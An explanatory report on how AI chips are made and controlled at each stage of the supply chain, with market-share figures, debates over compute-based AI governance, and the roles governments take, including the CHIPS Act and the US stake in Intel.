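# How governments secure chip and computing supply chains for AI safety

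## How AI chips are made and who controls each step

An AI chip is a processor with circuits suited to the arithmetic of large AI models. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres to supply compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. Only a few firms in a few countries can make the most advanced chips. Governments now treat their production as strategic, and some hope to use it to make AI safer. Governments seldom make chips themselves. They mostly influence private firms through subsidies, permits, technical standards, export controls and agreements with allies.

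All of these policies affect the same production chain. A company, usually American, designs the chip. A Taiwanese factory makes it using Dutch machines, and it is combined with Korean memory before it reaches a data centre. Customers may then use the chip remotely, even from another country.

### What the chips do

The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, which takes many small calculations done at the same time. Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, need the same kind of arithmetic. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the start of the current era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are different designs for the same work. Engineers measure this work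 in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single multiplication or addition. They rate a chip by how many operations it can do per second and a training run by how many it uses in total.

In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running a single copy may take only a few, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. Inference also fills large data centres, because a company with millions of users runs many copies at once.

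Developers have scaled up training partly by buying more chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI models and hardware, estimates that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer training runs for about 33% and better chips for about 27%, as cited in Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

Chips that share a training run must constantly exchange results, so operators link them through fast networks into a cluster. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system. Operators usually keep a cluster in one place, because communication over distance wastes computing time. A data centre is the building that houses the cluster, with its power supply and cooling, and may hold several clusters.

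### From design to finished wafer

Most firms that design AI chips do not own factories. The largest designer is Nvidia, which is based in California. AMD, Google and Amazon are also American, and Huawei is Chinese. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), these five firms had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity.

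The second figure is in H100-equivalents, which Epoch calculates by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the uncertainty in most of its estimates at about 1.5 times in either direction. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page has later data, which show that Broadcom, Google's TPU supplier, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

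Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a plan for billions of transistors into a design that a factory can make. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together hold over 85% of the EDA market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). All three have their main operations in the United States, although Siemens EDA has a German parent. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as IP cores, instead of designing every part themselves.

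The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan are the largest wafer makers, with GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea behind them. The foundry also needs gases, solvents and light-sensitive coatings, and Japanese firms are strong in the coatings. Each material has its own leading suppliers. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* describes some of these materials as hard to produce.

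A chip factory, or fab, builds each chip in layers. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects the pattern of one layer onto it. Other machines then etch away or deposit material according to that pattern, and the fab repeats the cycle dozens of times. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which can print features smaller than a virus. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that sells EUV machines. American and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment.

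A process node is one generation of this manufacturing process. The industry labels nodes in nanometres (5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm), and a lower number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The labels no longer match any physical length on the chip. "Leading-edge" refers to the newest generation available in volume. AI chips are not always the first to use it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of TSMC's 5 nm generation, and Nvidia's next line, Rubin, moves to 3 nm while TSMC is already expanding 2 nm output.

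TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, dominates fabrication. Counterpoint Research puts its share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC of China. For the second quarter, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports a TSMC share of 72.5%, close to Counterpoint's 73%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts a much lower 44% for the whole year, but uses a wider definition of the market that includes companies that manufacture their own designs.

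All three figures are too low for AI chips because they cover every kind of foundry work, including cheap chips for cars and household appliances. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, whoever designed them. The main exception is Huawei's Ascend chips, about 6% of AI chips in 2025, which come from a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC has the vast majority of global capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona and also in Japan and Germany.

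Two other firms, Intel and Samsung, work at the leading edge. Both brought 2 nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these were their own processors, for personal computers and phones respectively, and a foundry depends on orders from other companies. Manufacturing at close to the scale of single atoms is hard to copy, even for a company that has made chips for decades. In the third quarter, Counterpoint Research still saw Samsung's yield, the proportion of working chips on each wafer, as the key to winning advanced orders.

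### Memory, packaging and assembly

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron, the only American firm of the three, 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares can shift quickly among the three without a new company entering the market. The market for ordinary memory is a little more open. CXMT, a Chinese firm, has 10% of it, up from 4% a year earlier, but does not appear among the HBM suppliers.

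Memory has also become the most expensive part of the chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 gigabytes in the earlier H200. HBM's share of component costs grew from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Over the same two years, annual spending on components by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from $22 billion to $52 billion.

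Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. The usual method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than a conventional package. Memory makers ship their HBM to TSMC for this step, so for most AI chips, TSMC both makes the processor and packages it with the memory.

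The step that limits AI chip production changes from year to year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, when the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the limit. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all of the world's HBM. Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines, which memory makers must also buy from ASML. Leading-edge wafers were easier to get, since the four designers used only about 11% of them in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. Wafers are becoming harder to get as AI chips move to 3 nm, where TSMC's lines were already full in the third quarter of 2026.

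The chips go from TSMC to server assemblers, which mount them on boards with ordinary processors, networking parts and cooling. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, and American companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell finished servers under their own names. Market shares for AI servers alone are hard to find. Atradius, a trade credit insurer, attributes 65% of measured exports of "AI-enabling goods" to Asian economies, but that category also includes memory chips, network switches and chipmaking machines. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, that customer can be an assembler. Their sales records therefore may not show where a chip will run.

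The data centre operator comes next. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a countertop microwave. Cooling and other overheads roughly double that. By late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak electricity demand.

Many operators are cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each owned at most a small part of the compute they used as of early 2026. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

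| Step | Main countries | Capable firms | Latest share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States, China | Five large designers | Nvidia over 66% of AI computing capacity, late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Design software | United States (one firm with a German parent) | Three | Over 85% combined, 2026 | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Wafers and chemicals | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Five large wafer makers; many chemical suppliers | Differs by material | – |
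| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | One | ASML 100%, 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, then South Korea and the United States | Three | TSMC 75% of all foundry revenue, Q3 2026 (higher for AI chips) | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Three | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18%, Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | One dominant | TSMC nearly all CoWoS capacity, 2024–25 | Epoch AI |
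| Servers | Taiwan, United States, China | Several | Asia 65% of exports in a much broader class of goods | Atradius |
| Data centres and cloud | United States, then China | Five very large owners, many small ones | Five largest 71% of AI compute, Q4 2025 | Epoch AI |

### Where the finished chips are

Once assembled, AI chips are spread very unevenly across countries. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, leaving somewhat under a fifth for all other countries combined. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, similarly reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It adds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear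 to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Britain, Germany and Japan, long strong in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

China is a distant second to the United States in AI computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

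Ownership is even more heavily American. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It ranks Google first among owners because of Google's own TPUs. These companies often build abroad, so the chips they own are not always in the United States. The users may be in a different country from the chips, since developers can rent clusters abroad. The ownership estimates leave out chips smuggled into China.

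Nearly every AI chip is made in one company's fabs, but by the end of 2025 roughly 20 million of them had gone to buyers around the world. Measured by performance, most of that hardware is in relatively few large data centres, which Barnett thinks makes it easier to track. Smaller clusters are much harder to count, and a few GPUs are enough to run a copy of a frontier model.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total stock. Epoch AI found that, for designs since 2017, the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. These chips stay in wide use for other work after frontier developers have moved on.

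## Why governments that want safer AI look to chips

"Securing the chip supply chain" can mean three things. A government may want chips to keep reaching its own companies during a war, an earthquake or a trade dispute (supply). It may want a rival to get fewer or worse chips (denial). Or it may want to be able to see what people are using chips for and stop some of those uses (oversight). Oversight is closest to AI safety, but governments usually pursue it alongside the other two aims, and the three can conflict.

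Denying a country chips can hurt supply. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, China responded with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking, as Sastry and colleagues recount. Denial can also weaken oversight, because a country cut off from foreign chips has more reason to build a production chain that no foreign government can monitor. Measures that protect supply can weaken oversight too. Factories in more countries would protect buyers against a disaster in Taiwan, but Barnett warns that spreading out the industry would make new chips substantially harder to track.

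A single export rule can both deny access to computing power and add to oversight. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls. Its rule of 16 November 2026, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries remote use of large amounts of computing power. For oversight, BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

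The argument that control over chips can make AI safer has three premises:

1. The most dangerous AI systems take very large amounts of compute to build.
2. Governments can detect compute, withhold it and count it, and it comes from few suppliers.
3. Governments that hold this power will use it to lower risk.

The argument needs all three, and critics have attacked each of them.

### How much compute dangerous systems need

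The compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years, according to Sastry and colleagues. The computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers spent far more money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year and that the biggest training runs have passed 10^26 floating-point operations. At that pace, developers could train models in 2030 with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today.

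AI developers spend money on computing power because doing so has produced better models. Researchers have found that a model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Particular abilities are less predictable and can improve suddenly. New abilities therefore tend to appear first in the largest models, and new dangers probably will too.

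A government could instead wait and regulate how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but think them inadequate against the most severe risks. Running a single copy of a model takes little hardware, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states may hold some. A single use can also do disproportionate harm, for example if a model designs a new pathogen and someone shares the design. Barnett adds that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and that a state could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A dangerous model needs the most hardware during training.

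The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year as researchers find better algorithms and better data. Suppose a law applies to every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and some dangerous capability initially requires about that much compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will drop to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the original, after 1/log₁₀(*r*) years. That takes about 2.1 years if *r* is 3 and about seven months if *r* is 60. By then, a developer can train a model with the dangerous capability that the law doesn't cover.

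The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training, the main phase of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes refinements made after pre-training. The estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own view, falls in between.

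| Yearly fall in compute needed | Whose estimate | Time for a fixed threshold to lose a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median across capability levels | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average across capability levels | 7 months |

All of these estimates are uncertain. MIRI's figure of 60 depends on weights its author chose by judgement, and the same author forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's interval runs from 2 to 50, and the ranges in the published estimates it collected span 1.1 to 300. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date quickly, so researchers must fit trends to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which a careless reading of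 the data would imply a 5^12-fold improvement (about 244 million times) in a year. Still, almost every method points to a several-fold fall each year, so any threshold written as a fixed number will need regular, and possibly very frequent, revision.

Defenders of compute governance reply that although matching last year's best model gets cheaper, building this year's best model gets more expensive, so only a few companies can do it and a government can still regulate them. This is a good answer if the worry is about who reaches a new capability first, but a weaker one if the capability is dangerous whenever anyone has it. Suppose that training a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon initially takes 10^26 FLOP, and that a hidden group can manage 10^23. The group would have such a model after about 6.3 years at the 3-fold rate, or 20 months at the 60-fold rate. Controlling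 compute would give governments only that much time to prepare defences.

A second reply questions what the estimates measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a group with few chips benefits less from progress, and limits on compute would also slow progress itself. But the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolates to 10^23. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better data, including distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large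 one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability for 3% of the training compute. Distillation therefore lets a small developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for.

Distributed training raises a different problem because it reduces the need to keep a cluster in one place. Many copies of the model train on separate parts of the data and regularly combine their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that cut the communication between copies by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections are enough. The startup Prime Intellect used these methods to train INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, on chips on different continents that combined their results only once every 38 minutes.

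Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Regulators know who these companies are. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without anyone in charge, and a fully decentralised network would offer no obvious place to intervene and no central way to shut it down. The same methods could help a single developer evade a compute threshold by splitting one run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only a small job.

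These methods do not reduce the total compute a run needs, however, and the largest companies can adopt them too. By mid-2025, the main startups in decentralised training had raised only about $145 million, and their models performed worse than others of similar size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. Control over chip sales should last longer than the ability to spot a single huge site, because developers must still get the chips from somewhere. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable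 future.

Finally, developers can improve a trained model's results by letting it run longer on each question. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on certain science and mathematics tests, "reasoning" models matched the performance expected from ten times the training compute. On those tests, a model just under a training threshold could perform like one well over it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that the effect on policy depends on where the extra inference happens. If users pay for it each time they run the model, training thresholds become much less meaningful. If developers use it inside their own training programmes, the effects are harder to predict. Long inference also takes chips, and Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of it may be feasible only on large clusters. In that case, governments could still monitor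 those clusters, but they would have to track the running of models as well as their training.

### Whether governments can find, withhold and count compute

Sastry and colleagues give the standard account of why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. They name four properties.

First, large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A frontier cluster draws tens of megawatts or more and fills a building that can cover several football fields, so its owner needs construction permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. Even if a government finds the building, only the operator can see what the chips are doing.

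Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. The holder can disconnect the chip, and two users cannot have the same computing time at once. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who downloads a paper can copy it for almost nothing. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is, how much memory it has and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. No one can measure a research team's talent this way.

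Concentration, the dominance of a few suppliers described in the previous section, strengthens the other three. A government has few companies to deal with, and newcomers cannot quickly replace them. EUV machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate the main ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on each property. The ratings are their own judgement.

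| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

They argue that these properties could let a government see who can build advanced AI, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off compute to those who break them. They describe the more ambitious enforcement ideas, such as chips that stop working without a valid digital licence, as highly speculative.

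Not all of these properties last through the life of a chip. Excludability, the ability to keep others from using a chip, belongs to whoever possesses the chip. Before a sale, the governments of a few producing countries can decide who gets it. After the sale, the buyer decides, unless the hardware contains a lasting control. The buyer may then pass the chip on to someone the licence forbids. Concentrated manufacturing therefore gives a government one strong opportunity to act, at the point of sale.

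The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports his view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Defenders answer that they don't seek such control. AI chips are a small and distinct subset of all chips, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices and small clusters. This answer holds only as long as dangerous training needs large clusters of specialised chips, which algorithmic progress and distributed training could change.

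Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a different objection in *The LLM Mirage*. They accept that governments can count compute but deny that the count is a good guide to danger. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. Their main counterexamples are military, and no rule about frontier training runs would cover them. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, can be used to train models to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

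They also point to DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, strong Chinese language models trained on chips that complied with US export controls. This is weaker evidence for their case, because it shows that the controls still allowed capable chips, and compute could still matter a great deal.

Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponization by what a system can do and what its users intend, and testing for it directly. A test for chemical weapons, for instance, would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule and a workable way to make it. The results would determine which hardware, software or data to control. Gupta and Reddie concede that developers can tailor models to pass such tests and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

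Sastry and colleagues had already conceded much of this. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with less than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of their figure for models like GPT-4. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Compute controls cannot reach cases like these, and Sastry and colleagues recommend them only for risks from a small number of very large general models. The two sides disagree more about which harms matter most than about the facts. Compute is close to useless as a guide to the risks of targeting software in cheap drones, but for a general model whose abilities no one yet knows, it has one advantage over any test, because a regulator can estimate it before the model exists.

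### What governments would do with the power

A government that can find, withhold and count compute can do so for many purposes besides safety. The technical literature covers these other purposes much less than it covers chips, and most of the argument is about the United States.

Gupta and Reddie describe how quickly the purpose of chip controls can change. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the framework. It cited the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations, but did not discuss the weapons risks that had motivated the rule. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.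 BIS did not formally repeal the framework until November 2026, in a rule that tightened controls in other respects. Gupta and Reddie conclude that "security" had become a label for whatever threshold was convenient. Two years of one country's record cannot show how governments in general will behave, but they are a reason not to assume that a power created for safety will keep that purpose.

Rivalry could also make the danger worse. A country that loses access to chips has a stronger incentive to develop its own, and one that expects its lead to be temporary may hurry to exploit it. Sastry and colleagues note the concern that US controls are speeding up China's progress towards an independent supply chain. Others reply that China was pursuing independence long before October 2022. That may be right about China's intentions, but it doesn't show how much money and urgency the controls added.

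Defenders also see oversight as a way to slow the race to develop AI. According to Barnett, a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint requires each side to check what the others are doing. Chips are among the few things they could check, and proposals for international limits on AI development usually start with them. Denying a government foreign chips may undercut this, because that government then has little obvious reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

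The remaining objection is about power at home and over poorer countries. Sastry and colleagues, though broadly in favour of compute governance, warn that it could help suppress dissent and entrench authoritarian rule. Companies could also capture the regulator and use it against competitors. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and the wrong people could gain control of a remote off switch. Gupta and Reddie add that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small laboratories, and that for countries in the Global South, making AI safer by keeping compute scarce amounts to enforced underdevelopment. Some supporters of decentralised training want it as a check on concentrated power, which Kryś and colleagues list among its possible benefits, even though the same technology weakens oversight.

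Defenders reply in part that power over compute is already concentrated in a few chipmakers and cloud companies that no one elected. Sastry and colleagues observe that these companies do not seem to have used that power for political ends so far. The researchers also propose that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy by technical means, restrict compute controls to risks that justify acting in advance, periodically review which technologies are controlled, and attach legal safeguards to every control. Each of these limits depends on the conduct of the government it is meant to restrain.

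A more radical idea is to divide control over very large training runs among several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. Chips could block a run until every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. No party could then approve a run alone, but each could veto technical progress and would need sensitive details of the run to use that veto well. Sastry and colleagues think this might be justified only in extreme scenarios, and they disagree among themselves about which of the mechanisms they describe, if any, would be desirable.

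## Enabling, owning and producing: the roles a state can take

A government's power over chips depends partly on its dealings with the companies that make them. The US government writes export rules for chip companies, pays part of the cost of their factories, buys chips for its armed forces and, since August 2025, has owned part of Intel. Each role gives the government a different kind of influence over a company and exposes taxpayers to a different kind of loss, though people call all of them industrial policy.

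### Six roles and how to tell them apart

To identify a state's role, it helps to ask who loses money if the project fails, who chooses what the factory makes, and who runs it.

| Role | What the state does | Who bears the loss | Who chooses what is made | Who runs the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setter | Permits or forbids activities, or sets standards for them | The company | The company, within the rules | The company |
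| Funder | Gives grants or tax credits | The state up to the amount of aid, the company beyond it | The company, though the state may select projects | The company |
| Buyer | Orders chips for its own use | The company if costs overrun a fixed price, the state if it overpays | The state, for its own orders | The company |
| Guarantor | Promises to repay the company's lenders if the company cannot | The state, once the company defaults | The company, within the terms of the guarantee | The company |
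| Shareholder | Owns part of the company | All the owners, in proportion to their shares | The board, which the shareholders elect | Managers whom the board appoints |
| Producer | Owns the factory and directs its output | The state | The state | State employees, or a contractor under state orders |

The first four roles are all enabling, because private firms still make the decisions about production. Shareholding is harder to classify, because the control it gives a government varies. A government with 5% of the shares and no board seat does not direct the company, while one with 60% can replace the board. Even a small holding can carry a veto over certain decisions, so the size of a stake matters less than the rights that come with it. A state is still enabling as long as private managers decide what to make and run the plant, even if most of the money is public.

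The fab at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which makes radiation-resistant chips for US nuclear weapons, is a rare case of direct state production. The government owns the site and decides what it makes, and a contractor operates it. The plant is small and does not make leading-edge chips.

### Why a state might go further than enabling

The sociologist Peter Evans sorted state roles in a similar way in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), a study of how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. In his terms, a state can be a custodian, which regulates, or a demiurge, which produces goods itself. It can also be a midwife, which coaxes private firms into a new industry, or practise husbandry, which means supporting and prodding firms that already exist. Evans concluded that midwifery and husbandry served these industries better than state production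 did. But both need an unusual civil service, whose officials know companies well enough to understand their problems and are independent enough to refuse their requests. Without that independence, officials end up serving the companies' interests.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues for a bolder state in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). American public agencies funded much of the early research behind the internet, GPS and touchscreens, when private investors thought the risk too high or the wait too long. Companies later took most of the profit. Mazzucato wants governments to get some of it, for instance through shares or royalties, so that a few successes can pay for many failures. She also values the state as a source of patient capital, money whose owner can wait many years for a return. Critics answer that governments already collect a return through taxes.

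*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), by the economists Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, reviews the evidence on whether industrial policies work. Older studies often found that industries with government support did badly, but this proves little because governments tend to support industries already in trouble. Newer studies make more careful comparisons and reach more favourable results. The usual objections remain, that officials don't know enough to pick winners and that companies will bend policy to their own interests. Most of the evidence concerns subsidies and trade protection, so it supports enabling more directly than it supports ownership.

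The strongest economic argument for spending public money on chipmaking is that a second or third source of leading-edge chips would protect every buyer against a disaster in Taiwan, yet no single buyer wants to pay for it. That justifies paying somebody to build the factory, but leaves open whether the state should ask for shares in return.

### The CHIPS Act and its conditions

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion in incentives for factories. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a qualifying plant, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Any company that meets the criteria can claim the credit, whereas the Commerce Department awards grants by comparing applications and negotiating a contract with each winner.

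Those contracts contain conditions that give the funder leverage over the company. A company that takes a grant may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China or certain other countries for ten years. The Act also limits joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign entities, and it bars companies from spending the money on dividends or share buybacks. Under the original contracts, companies with large awards also had to share some of their profits if a project did much better than forecast. Commerce paid in instalments as companies reached agreed milestones, and it could reclaim money from a company that broke the terms.

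Commerce still offers aid of this kind. According to a legal update on Mondaq, one programme offers grants or loans for plants that make chipmaking materials and equipment. Applicants must have an offer of support from a state or local government, make commitments to workers and the community, and secure training commitments from local colleges or similar bodies. "Foreign entities of concern", a legal category that covers companies controlled by certain governments, cannot apply.

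The CHIPS Act is enabling on all three tests. The state risks its grant, but the company risks much more, decides what to make and runs the plant. The grant's conditions give the government some say over where a company expands and with whom it does research. They were written for industrial and military competition with China, and the main ones do not cover what customers do with the chips.

### How the government came to own part of Intel

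Intel was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act, but by early 2025 it had received only $2.2 billion. On 22 August 2025 it agreed to give the government shares in return for the rest. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file with the securities regulator after major events, puts the federal payments at $8.87 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's factory grant and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make trusted chips for the Defense Department. The government had already awarded both sums, so the deal gave Intel no extra money, but Intel was paid sooner and with fewer conditions.

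In exchange, Intel issued 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. About 274.6 million went to the department when the deal closed. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, and Commerce receives them at $20 a share as it makes the Secure Enclave payments. If Commerce doesn't make some of those payments, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half, so Intel carries part of the risk that the government won't pay.

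The deal also removed most of the conditions on the grant. According to Intel's second notice a few days later, its *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing, the removed conditions were the project milestones, the sharing of excess cash flow, and workforce requirements beyond those in ordinary law. The limits on expansion in certain foreign countries, on joint research and on the use of the money stayed in force, as did a ban on selling control of the company to prohibited buyers. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.87 billion on eligible projects. Commerce became an owner but lost the power to withhold money if Intel failed to build what it had promised.

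The shares give the government little to replace that power. When it announced the deal, Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat or special right to information. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board opposes. It can vote freely only in limited cases, such as on a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government or Intel's ability to keep to the agreement. Two months later, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said of the government, "We generally talk to them like Fidelity", a fund manager that also owns Intel shares (Newsio, *3 takeaways from Intel earnings*, 2025).

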